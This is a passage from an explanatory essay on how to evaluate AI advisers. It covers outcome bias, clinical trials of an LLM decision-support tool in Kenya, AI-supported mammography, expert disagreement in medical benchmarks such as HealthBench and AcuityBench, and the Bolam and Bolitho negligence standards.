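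These figures assume that returns are normally distributed and independent from one period to the next. Ledoit and Wolf (2008), in *Robust performance hypothesis testing with the Sharpe ratio*, point out that the standard test is invalid when extreme returns are more common than in a normal distribution or when returns depend on earlier ones. Many investments have both features, so 80 years is only a rough guide. Still, it helps to explain why so many differences in the out-of-sample tests of 1/N were not statistically significant. Carlin and colleagues' test of chatbots' stock picks lasted six months. Over that period, the standard error at a correlation of 0.9 would be 0.63, larger than either Sharpe ratio in the example.

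Testing many advisers makes false positives more likely. If an evaluator tests 20 chatbots with no skill, and each independently has a 5% chance of looking skilful by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look skilful. O'Connor warns that an investor who keeps searching until something looks significant will tend to pick the luckiest option.

### A good decision with a bad result

People also judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, chest pain has forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician decides to operate. The students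 rated this decision 0.85 on average when told that the operation had succeeded, and −0.05 when told that the man had died.

The physician had the same information in both versions. Even if only patients who survived it could expect to reach 70, the operation raised the man's expected remaining life from 10 years to 13.8 (92% of 15), so the decision was easy to defend whether or not he survived.

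Across all pairs of cases, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher after a success. The true effect may be larger, because the same students rated both versions and many remembered their earlier answers. The participants Baron and Hershey asked said they shouldn't take outcomes into account, but they did so anyway. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 692 people and again found that outcomes influenced the ratings.

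An outcome is sometimes fair evidence about a decision. If a surgeon leaves no notes and the patient dies, the death is some reason to suspect that the surgeon missed something. A bad outcome is weaker evidence against a chatbot's advice, because an evaluator can usually read everything the user told the chatbot.

Outcomes are also informative over a series of similar decisions. If a physician estimates that an operation carries an 8% risk of death, one death is almost no evidence about whether the estimate was right. But if 60 patients died in 500 such operations, when a risk of 8% predicts 40, the physician was probably underestimating the risk.

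### Fewer errors, but no clear gain in health

One way to prevent outcome bias is to have people rate a decision without knowing its outcome. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) did this in a study of Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Penda had built a tool called AI Consult, based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that checks clinicians' notes during a visit. It shows a green light if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. Clinicians have to acknowledge a red light before going on, but they still make every decision.

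Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. After a month of getting used to the tool, clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

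Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients didn't answer.

These results are compatible, because most people recover from a cough or a fever even if the treatment is wrong. The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool, yet only about 4% of the patients who answered felt no better a week later. Recovery is therefore a weak test of the advice. The physicians' ratings have a different weakness. The physicians saw only the written record, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care.

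Korom and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the records, and its ratings showed a larger reduction in treatment errors (22%). They suggest that this may reflect Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim for it. The clinicians had spent weeks revising their notes to meet one language model's criteria, and a different language model then rated those notes.

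Some results can make bad advice look good. Of the patients who received medicines that a physician rated inappropriate, 7.9% later sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues think patients were less likely to go elsewhere if they felt they had been given the medicine they needed. If an evaluator measured success by patient loyalty, a tool that discouraged unnecessary antibiotics might look harmful.

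Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues later ran a randomised trial of the same tool, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, and made patients' results the main test. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, including return visits with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, missed diagnoses and deaths. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which events qualified, without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

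Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinician had the tool and for 2.0% of the 4,654 whose clinician did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with the tool while the adjusted odds were lower, probably because some clinics had far more patients in one group than in the other. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without.

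The trial was large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, but reliably detecting a fall to 1.5% would take more than 30,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rare events, such as hospital admissions and deaths, would take over 100,000.

The family physicians again preferred the records of clinicians who had the tool. For these records, the odds that they agreed the diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds that they agreed the treatment plan was appropriate were 71% higher. There is good evidence that the tool improves care as physicians judge it from the record, but not yet that it makes patients healthier.

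Fourteen days may have been too short. Untreated high blood pressure, for example, does most of its damage over years. But the trial also measured how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure, and found no improvement. Agweyu and colleagues say the right main outcome for such a general tool is still an open question.

### When finding more cancers may not be better

Breast cancer screening seems to have a more obvious measure of success, since its purpose is to find cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard or AI-supported screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every scan. In AI-supported screening, an AI system helped determine whether one or two radiologists should read each scan, and helped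 them find suspicious areas.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. Sensitivity is the proportion of cancers that screening found rather than missed. Specificity is the proportion of women without cancer who got a clear result. The first row of the table follows from the interval cancers and sensitivity.

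| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening therefore found more cancers without increasing false alarms. It also reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to Lund University, whose researchers ran the trial.

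But it found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Since the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have started with about the same number of cancers. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the remaining 1.2 per 1,000 would otherwise have come to light after the two years, or never.

If these cancers would have grown, finding them early helps patients, because small tumours are easier to treat. Lund University says most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

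If some of the cancers found by screening would never have caused symptoms, finding them is overdiagnosis. A woman might have surgery and radiotherapy that she didn't need, and her doctors would count her as a success. The worry is greatest for in-situ cancers, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond where they formed. The cardiologist Eric Topol reports that AI-supported screening found 24% more invasive cancers and 29% more cancers overall, so in-situ findings must have risen by more than 29%.

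The higher sensitivity doesn't resolve this, because sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, harmless or not. If all 1.4 additional cancers had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 1.76, sensitivity would still have risen from 73.8% to about 78%.

Interval cancers are better evidence, because screening can't reduce them by finding harmless tumours. There were 75 invasive interval cancers with AI support and 89 without it. Excluding the luminal A subtype, which tends to be the least aggressive, there were 43 with AI support and 59 without it. This suggests that at least some of the additional cancers were worth finding. But differences of this size could be due to chance, and the trial's formal conclusion was only that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse on interval cancers.

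Researchers also disagree about how to measure overdiagnosis. *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, lists several choices that affect the estimates. One is how long to follow the women, since a tumour that would cause symptoms in five years looks harmless after two. Another is whether to include in-situ cancers. The rate also depends on the denominator. If one of the eight cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group were harmless, overdiagnosis would be 12.5% of cancers but 0.1% of women screened.

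Longer follow-up could settle some of this, and a trial that counted deaths from breast cancer would measure something closer to what women care about. But even if everyone agreed that screening led to three unnecessary operations for each death it prevented, women could still disagree about whether that was acceptable, and an evaluator who scores screening by the number of cancers found makes that judgment for them.

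### When results are a good reference standard

Results work well as a reference standard when there are many similar cases, feedback is quick and people agree on how to measure success. Suppose a chatbot estimates the chance that a child with a fever has malaria. A clinic can test hundreds of children and get the results the same day, and nobody disputes that the estimates should match the test results. If 30% of the children whom the chatbot gave a 10% chance have malaria, those estimates are too low, whatever experts think of its reasoning.

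Advice about how much of a pension to hold in shares meets none of these conditions. The result takes decades to appear, and people disagree about how to weigh a larger pension against a safer one. Following more clients doesn't help much, because clients who take the same advice in the same years all live through the same market, whereas patients with fevers are roughly separate cases.

The evaluator also has to know what would have happened under different advice. This is easier in finance, where anyone can look up what another portfolio would have earned. Medical researchers need a control group to estimate this. In law, a client who settles a case never finds out what the court would have awarded, and a large group of similar cases is hard to find for comparison.

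Quick feedback matters especially for AI because companies replace their models so often. The trial by Agweyu and colleagues followed each patient for only 14 days, but much stronger models were available by the time the results came out in 2026. The trial had tested GPT-4o as released in May 2025.

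## Expert panels that do not agree: the medical case

A panel of physicians can score a chatbot's answer the day it appears, without waiting to see whether the patient recovers. Both studies of Penda Health's clinic tool used physicians this way. But physicians often disagree, so an evaluator first has to turn several opinions into an answer key. The method she chooses can determine whether a chatbot looks poor, average or better than the experts.

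### How a panel becomes an answer key

The evaluator first decides whom to recruit. *Human expertise or artificial intelligence*, a study of nail disorders, reported agreement of 0.57 among residents, 0.74 among board-certified dermatologists and 0.92 among specialists in nail disease, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is roughly chance. A panel of residents would therefore have given a much noisier answer key than a panel of specialists.

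The physicians' specialty matters too. Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 emergency physicians for *AcuityBench* to judge how urgently people needed care. Emergency physicians regularly see patients whose mild symptoms turn out to be serious, while family doctors see many more whose symptoms go away, so the two groups might reasonably give different answers to the same message.

Next, the evaluator decides what the panel will see. If the physicians read only what the user told the chatbot, the comparison is fair, but they may have to guess at things they would normally ask about or examine. If they also see test results, their answers will be better, but the chatbot never had that information. The evaluator should also hide any existing answer, because people tend to stay close to one they have already seen.

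Finally, she has to combine the opinions. Counting votes is simple but discards the minority view. Discussion lets physicians correct slips, such as a missed drug interaction, but a confident senior colleague may simply win the argument. In some studies, another physician settles disagreements. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, point out that this adds only one more opinion, since a different adjudicator might have decided the other way.

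The evaluator can also keep the disagreement by storing the answer as a soft label, which records the distribution of opinions. *The problem with the ‘truth’* recommends this for endometriosis, a disease in which tissue similar to the lining of the womb grows elsewhere. Scans, surgical reports and tissue samples often conflict, and experts tend to describe degrees of suspicion instead of giving a definite yes or no.

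Many teams then have someone check the answer key. For *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, a second group of physicians checked 15,982 records and corrected 17.1% of them. Three language models also voted on whether to adopt the corrections, so the key depended partly on the kind of system it was meant to test.

### Six would treat and four would wait

Suppose ten physicians read the same case, and six would treat the patient now while four would wait. A chatbot always recommends waiting. If the evaluator counts only the majority's choice as correct, the chatbot scores 0%. If she instead compares its answer with that of a physician drawn at random, the two agree 40% of the time.

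To judge whether 40% is low, she can work out how often two of the physicians agree with each other. Ten physicians form 45 pairs. In 15 pairs both would treat and in 6 both would wait, so 21 of the 45 pairs (47%) agree.

| | Score against the majority | Agreement with a randomly drawn physician |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that always recommends waiting | 0% | 40% |
| Chatbot that always recommends treatment | 100% | 60% |
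| Average physician on the panel | 60% | 47% (with another member) |

The first chatbot is always wrong when scored against the majority, although four of the ten physicians would have given the same advice. The second chatbot scores far better than the physicians, but it can do this without being better at medicine, by giving the most popular answer every time.

Over a hundred cases like this one, the first chatbot would still be biased towards waiting, because it would never recommend treatment and the physicians would recommend it 60% of the time. That bias is 60 percentage points when measured against the soft label, but 100 against the majority label, which counts every case as if all physicians would recommend treatment.

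Soft labels are best for scoring a chatbot that gives probabilities. If 60% of the panel would treat a patient, a chatbot that estimates a 60% chance that a physician would treat matches the panel exactly. But a patient usually needs a recommendation. Always recommending treatment in such cases would match a randomly chosen physician more often than recommending it at random 60% of the time, just as always guessing red worked best in the experiment with coloured lights.

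### Agreement beyond chance

Two physicians who both treat nearly everyone will agree often even if neither looks at the patients. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two people, corrects for this:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

Here *pₒ* is the observed rate of agreement and *pₑ* is the rate expected if each person kept the same overall proportions of answers but gave them at random. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement at the chance rate gives 0.

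Suppose two physicians agree on 80 of 100 cases and each treats 60% of patients. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52) = 0.58. If each treats 90% of patients, chance agreement rises to 0.82 and the same 80 agreements give a kappa of −0.11. An evaluator should also report the raw agreement, since a low kappa may mean only that one answer is much more common than the other. The nail study instead used AC1, which is less sensitive to this problem.

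Kappa also exposes advice that never varies. A chatbot that always recommends waiting, or always recommends treatment, has a kappa of zero with any physician whose recommendations vary, because their agreement is exactly what chance would produce. This is true even if the chatbot matches the majority recommendation in every case.

Agreement among physicians can be low. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, cite trials of psychiatric diagnosis in which the kappa for major depression was 0.28, although the psychiatrists used the same written criteria. They also cite a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists matched the reference diagnosis 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, a borderline finding. When pathologists reviewed the same atypia slides again, they repeated their earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

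### HealthBench and its successors

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is one of the best-known tests of medical chatbots. Its physicians wrote lists of criteria rather than one correct answer for each question. A criterion might be whether the reply tells the user to seek emergency care, and the physicians gave each one between −10 and 10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, identifies which criteria a reply meets. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test with a similar design, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations.

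To check those decisions, physicians judged a sample of replies themselves. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of their verdicts on 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these pairs. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time, so two physicians answering at random in that proportion would agree on about 65% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore only about 0.37.

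GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with each other. On a measure that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met", it scored 0.71, while physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against one another, depending on the topic. This is a good result for an automatic grader, but it does not show that the grader is right when physicians disagree. In 94% of cases only two physicians gave a verdict, so when they disagreed, there was no majority to compare the grader with.

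Borgohain and Mariathas also looked at why physicians disagreed. Differences in how strict the physicians were accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts. Missing information mattered more, as physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. When the conversation was clear but the medicine was uncertain, the rate was almost the same, at 13.4%.

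One possible explanation is that physicians who disagree about a treatment can still agree that a reply should mention the uncertainty. If so, criteria about mentioning uncertainty hide some medical disagreement instead of resolving it. Missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so adding context to every conversation would reduce the disagreement but leave most of it in place.

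A successor for questions from clinicians, HealthBench Professional, appeared in April 2026. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes it as 525 cases, each with its own criteria written by physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives the scores, which are out of 100:

| Source of the replies | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
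| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Physicians, with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |

The physicians' low score makes sense if the reference standard is a complete reply rather than what a good physician would say. The criteria describe everything a reply was meant to include, and a busy clinician writing to a colleague may leave out much of it. Longer replies can pick up more points, so the scoring adjusts for length. The test also includes 3.5 times as many of the hardest conversations as a representative sample would, and about a third of its cases come from physicians who were trying to make the models fail. The scores therefore don't measure how often a physician or a chatbot gives bad advice in ordinary practice.

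*ClinConsensus* is stricter about partial answers. Each of its 2,500 cases has 30 criteria, and a reply that meets fewer than 10 of them gets no credit. This prevents a model from collecting points for many inadequate replies, but moving the threshold slightly could change the scores considerably.

Another approach is to rely less on opinion. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), every criterion that makes a medical claim cites a specific passage in a published source. Readers can check the criterion against that passage, but it usually comes from a guideline written by a committee of experts, so the standard still depends partly on expert opinion. Ten models scored between 0.975 and 0.997 on questions about what the guidelines recommend, but only 0.182 to 0.447 on real laboratory cases, where they had to apply the evidence to a patient.

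### Scoring models when the answer is uncertain

Dermatologists often give a ranked list of possible conditions, called a differential diagnosis, instead of a single answer. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studies how to score a model against several such lists.

Suppose one dermatologist lists eczema first and psoriasis second, another lists psoriasis and then eczema, and a third lists eczema and then a fungal infection. A simple way to combine the lists is to give one point for each first place and half a point for each second. Eczema gets 2.5 points (56% of the total), psoriasis 1.5 (33%) and the fungal infection 0.5 (11%). The usual evaluation accepts only eczema and counts psoriasis as wrong.

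With only three lists, even the percentages are uncertain, because another three dermatologists might have put psoriasis first. Stutz and colleagues therefore use a statistical model to generate many sets of probabilities consistent with the lists. They score the AI system against each set and average the results. If eczema comes first in 70% of the sets, a system that answers eczema gets 0.7 for the case instead of 1. They found that ignoring the uncertainty made AI systems look better than they were.

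Uncertain answers can also hide real differences between models and experts. Rikhye (2024), in *Closing the AI generalization gap by adjusting for dermatology condition distribution differences*, reports how often an AI system and dermatologists included the reference condition among their top three, grouped by how far a panel of three dermatologists had agreed. In one dataset, the results were:

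| Agreement on the panel | AI system | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|
| All three agreed | 82% | 92% |
| Two of three agreed | 75% | 75% |
| None agreed | 63% | 62% |

The AI system scored ten percentage points lower than the dermatologists on cases with a clear answer, and about the same as them on cases without one. In a second dataset, the dermatologists did better on both kinds of case, but their lead was 23 points on the clear cases and 11 on the unclear ones.

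Elangovan and colleagues model a physician's agreement with the majority as the flip of a biased coin. If the chance of agreement is 60% on each case, a competent physician should score about 60%, and has only about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring 80 or more on a hundred cases. Someone who guesses between two answers will score about 50%. If the physicians all agree, the competent physician's score approaches 100% while the guesser's stays at 50%. The test therefore distinguishes skill from guessing much better when the experts agree.

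In one study of 500 chest X-rays, five radiologists provided the answer key and three others were compared against it. The three matched the answer key 95% of the time when all five agreed, and 63% of the time when the five split three to two.

One task was to spot medical devices such as tubes on X-rays. It was scored by F1, which penalizes both missed findings and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Where the panel was unanimous, the radiologists scored 0.98, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 0.22 lower. Where the panel split three to two, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models averaged 0.76. The radiologists' score fell because the answer key for these cases was close to arbitrary, while the models' score hardly changed. The models' lead here therefore does not mean that they read difficult X-rays better than radiologists.

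A claim that a model performs as well as the experts is weak unless the evaluator also reports its results on the cases where the experts agreed.

### Does rescoring change the rankings?

Soft labels lower nearly every model's score, but this matters little to someone choosing between models unless the order changes. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025) scored image models on chest X-ray and skin tasks, first against majority labels and then against the proportion of experts who saw the finding. The order changed on many tasks, sometimes including first place. In a related test of methods for finding mislabelled images, the top method stayed first, but the second-place method dropped nearly to the bottom.

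Soft labels also gave more stable rankings than majority labels when Lionetti and colleagues repeatedly resampled the experts' annotations. However, most of the models were small and old, and the tasks were yes-or-no questions about images, so the result may not apply to chatbots that give advice.

*AcuityBench* is closer to advice. Each physician read a description or message and chose one of four levels of care: staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24–48 hours, or going to an emergency department immediately. They could also choose two neighbouring levels if both were defensible. Five physicians rated each of 667 cases, and Linzmayer and colleagues classed 217 cases as ambiguous because the physicians disagreed so much. The researchers asked 12 language models about each case five times and compared the spread of answers with the spread of physicians' opinions.

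No model matched the physicians closely, and the models' answers were generally less spread out than the physicians'. The models' ranking depended on how the researchers measured the gap. One measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, ignores the order of the levels, so if all the physicians would send a patient to a doctor within weeks, a model that always says 24–48 hours is as far off as one that always says emergency. The Wasserstein distance counts how many levels separate the answers, so the model that always says emergency is twice as far off.

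Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had come second on the cases with an agreed answer, did fairly well on the first measure but worst of the 12 models on the second. The second measure seems better for advice about urgency, since sending someone to hospital unnecessarily is a bigger mistake than suggesting an appointment too early. But all 12 models were between 0.82 and 0.96 levels from the physicians, so the ranks reflect only small differences in performance.

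The form of the question had a clearer effect. On 527 cases with one agreed level, Claude Opus 4.7 came first when the models chose from the four options and sixth when they replied in conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to be too urgent when choosing from the options (too urgent in 18% of cases, not urgent enough in 3%) but not urgent enough in conversation (7% and 17%). An evaluator who tested it only with multiple choice would have warned of unnecessary trips to hospital, although the greater risk in conversation was delayed care.

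Linzmayer and colleagues also tried using a model as the adjudicator. They showed GPT-5.4 the physicians' ratings for the ambiguous cases and asked it to choose one level. An expert who reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases agreed with GPT-5.4 on 10 and with the panel's median on only 6. The sample is small, and another expert might have preferred the panel. But the expert thought GPT-5.4 had described the source of the disagreement well in all 20 cases, which suggests language models may be more useful for explaining disputes than for settling them.

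Some disputed labels are wrong. MedCalc-Bench, a widely used test in which models calculate medical risk scores, took many of its answers from an earlier model, GPT-4. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, estimated that at least 27% of the answers were wrong or impossible to calculate. One formula counted part of a coma score twice, and another answer corrected a patient's sodium level for high blood sugar even though their blood sugar was low.

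The old answers had understated the accuracy of leading models by 16 to 23 percentage points. Four models had scored between 62.5% and 69.4% against those answers. The corrections and the original scores each varied by about 7 points, so the corrections were enough to change the models' ranking. When experts can show that a label doesn't follow its stated formula, the evaluator should correct it rather than use a soft label, which would preserve the mistake as if it were an opinion.

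*STABLEVAL* (2026) recommends estimating how strict and reliable each annotator is and how ambiguous each case is, then using these estimates in the score. This would help on a panel with a few very harsh members. It would probably do little on HealthBench, because the physicians were about equally strict and mostly disagreed about particular cases.

### The age to begin breast screening

Sometimes whole organisations disagree. Suppose a 42-year-old woman with an average risk of breast cancer asks a chatbot whether to have a mammogram, and it tells her to wait until she is 50. Guideline makers differ on whether this is good advice.

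| Organisation | Age to start | How often at first |
|---|---|---|
| American College of Radiology | 40 | Every year |
| US Preventive Services Task Force (2024) | 40 | Every two years |
| American Cancer Society (2015) | 45, or 40 if the woman wishes | Every year |
| European Commission guideline | 45 | Every two or three years |
| Canadian task force (2024 draft) | 50, or 40 if an informed woman wishes | Every two or three years |
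| National Health Service, UK | 50 | Every three years |

The organisations have access to largely the same trials. They agree that screening people in their forties prevents some deaths but also causes false alarms, unnecessary biopsies and some treatment of harmless cancers. They disagree mostly about whether the benefit is large enough to justify these harms.

The US task force's modellers estimated that starting screening at 40 instead of 50 would prevent about 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women over a lifetime. If it also causes 500 more false alarms, which is close to what they found, that is about 385 for each death prevented. A woman who would accept 1,000 false alarms to prevent one death should start at 40, and one who would accept only 100 should wait. Counting unnecessary treatment would make the comparison less favourable to earlier screening, but someone would still have to decide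 how much weight to give it.

Facts also play a part. Until 2024, the US task force recommended starting breast cancer screening at 50. It lowered the age partly because more women in their forties were getting the disease, and because Black women are about 40% more likely than white women to die of it. A public health service, unlike an American professional society, also has to consider what else its radiologists could do with the time.

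The simplest way to score the chatbot is to use the guideline of the country where the woman lives. In OpenAI's tests, physicians counted a failure to tailor advice to local healthcare as a fault. By this standard, the advice to wait is right in London and wrong in New York. This is reasonable if the woman wants to know what her health service will offer. If she wants to know whether screening is worth it for her, the answer depends more on her values than on where she lives, and a chatbot that states a single age as settled fact leaves out the main thing she needs to decide.

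An evaluator who pooled 60 American and 40 British physicians into one panel would get the same 60–40 split as in the earlier example. The soft label would describe the panel accurately, but it would reflect how many physicians she recruited from each country, not how uncertain the medicine is.

### Shared training and conflicts of interest

Agreement among experts is weaker evidence if they share sources of error. For much of the twentieth century, physicians blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. In the 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was involved in many ulcers. A panel in 1980 would probably have agreed that antibiotics were the wrong treatment, and a soft label based on its answers would have shown almost no doubt.

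A larger panel would not have helped much. If the errors of *n* experts are equally variable and each pair has a correlation of ρ, their average is only as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.5, ten experts are worth 1.8 independent ones and a hundred are worth 1.98. Averaging removes the noise that is specific to each expert, but not a bias that all of them learned from the same textbooks.

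The same problem affects panels of language models. In *Benchmarks Are Not Validation*, Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) call it the "agreement illusion", in which AI judges share blind spots and agree on a wrong answer. Ye and colleagues used five copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro to recalculate the medical scores. They acknowledge that a vote among the copies would not catch a mistake they all made, so they also had physicians calculate 50 of the most disputed answers. The recalculated answers matched the physicians' 74% of the time, compared with 20% for the original ones.

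Recruiting different kinds of expert works better than recruiting more of the same kind. In the nail study, the AI systems agreed fairly well with one another (0.66), but they agreed with the dermatologists no better than chance. A panel of only one group would have made the answers seem more certain than they were.

Experts can also have a financial interest in the answer. Radiologists earn money from reading mammograms, and their professional body recommends more screening than the other organisations in the table. Radiologists also know more than most physicians about what early screening can find, so the recommendation could still be right. Organisations that pay for screening have a financial interest in less of it. An evaluator can report results separately for experts with and without a financial interest and see whether the verdict changes.

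Tests built by AI companies can also favour those companies' own models. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians who review example replies, describe ideal behaviour and identify failures. Their feedback informs both ChatGPT's answers and the criteria that OpenAI uses to measure them. If those physicians have good judgment, this should make ChatGPT better, but it also gives OpenAI's models an advantage over competitors whose physicians may have wanted something slightly different. A high score also can't show whether the physicians' shared opinions are right.

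OpenAI also had a separate panel of physicians compare ChatGPT's replies with replies written by physicians, and the panel preferred those from GPT-5.5 Instant. Using a separate panel reduces the problem, but OpenAI still ran the comparison and chose which qualities to rate. A stronger test would use physicians OpenAI had not recruited or instructed.

### Expert panels outside medicine

A study of payment risk shows how much a finding of bias can depend on the comparison group. In *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five language models to explain why some kinds of business, such as casinos, have more fraud and disputed payments than others, such as grocery stores. Each model then scored all five sets of explanations, including its own, out of ten.

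GPT-5.1 gave its own explanations 8.80, almost exactly matching the 8.81 they received from 26 payments industry experts. Its score looked too low when compared with the other four models' average, which was 0.33 points higher, because the models scored explanations 0.46 points higher than the experts did on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own explanations 9.34, while the experts gave them 8.20.

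Comparing each judge's score with the average of the others makes at least one judge look harsh unless they all agree, because the differences always add up to zero. This happens even if every judge is too generous.

The experts are a better reference here than the other models, but they all came from one payment network, and Wang and colleagues work for Visa. The team therefore also compared the models' risk levels with four years of transaction data. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched the data best, with a correlation of 0.77. GPT-5.1, whose explanations the experts had ranked second, came fourth with 0.56. Each model had classified only 15 kinds of business, so much of that difference could be luck. The comparison also can't show whether GPT-5.1 judged its own explanations fairly, because it only tests whether the risk levels were right.

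In research, experts' opinions may be the only reference available for years. TASTE, a test that Baig, Joren and Benton published in August 2026, contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the model has to pick the one in each pair that experts preferred. The best model matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, while guessing would give 50% and humans score an estimated 77%.

A score of 60% is therefore about a third of the way from guessing to human performance. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about five points, so the score is only about two standard errors above guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored close to 50% and one scored below it.

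A score of 90% would be hard to interpret. The model might judge research better than most experts do, or it might have learned to predict what this group of experts likes, as the chatbot that always recommended treatment predicted the majority opinion among physicians. To find out which, someone would have to fund both proposals in many of the pairs and see which research turned out to be more useful, and experts might disagree about that too.

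## Accepting a range of answers: the legal standard of care

An evaluator who scores by majority vote counts competent physicians in the minority as wrong. Courts usually avoid this in negligence cases by asking whether a professional fell below an acceptable standard. British judges have held since the 1950s that more than one answer can meet that standard.

### From Bolam to Bolitho

In 1954 John Bolam was treated for depression at the Friern psychiatric hospital in London, according to MDDUS's *A responsible body of medical men* (2021). His doctor gave him electroconvulsive therapy, which passes a current through the brain to cause a seizure, without a relaxant drug or physical restraints. Bolam fractured a hip, and nobody had warned him of this risk. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use relaxants or restraints and whether to warn patients of the risks, and some thought that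 restraints could make a fracture more likely.

When Bolam sued, Mr Justice McNair told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice "accepted as proper by a responsible body of medical men". The jury found for the hospital. Courts now apply this Bolam test well beyond medicine. isurv's *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee*, a page for surveyors, calls it the widely accepted test of professional negligence in all fields.

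The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied the test strictly in *Maynard v West Midlands Regional Health Authority*. Two consultants thought their patient probably had tuberculosis but operated to rule out a cancer, and the operation damaged her vocal cords. She did have tuberculosis. The Lords held that she could not win by finding competent experts who would have waited before operating, because equally competent experts supported the operation. It also did not matter that the operation had turned out to be unnecessary. The court thus excluded the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey later measured in their students.

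One objection is that the test lets a profession set its own standard. If enough respected doctors follow a bad practice, Bolam protects them. *The Rise of “The Bolam Test”* (1995) argued that judges had deferred too much and should firmly reassert control over what doctors owe their patients.

Two years later the Lords took back some of that control in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997). A two-year-old boy in hospital had trouble breathing, and the doctor the nurses called did not come. His breathing failed, his heart stopped, and he suffered catastrophic brain damage. The doctor admitted that she should have come, but said her absence had made no difference because she would not have put a tube into his airway anyway. The court therefore had to decide whether not inserting the tube would itself have been negligent, and the experts disagreed.

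The Lords held that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion that cannot withstand logical analysis. The experts must have weighed the risks against the benefits and reached a conclusion they can defend. The boy's family still lost, because the Lords found the case against the tube logical. The procedure carried risks, and the boy had seemed well between attacks. The Lords expected judges to reject expert opinion only rarely.

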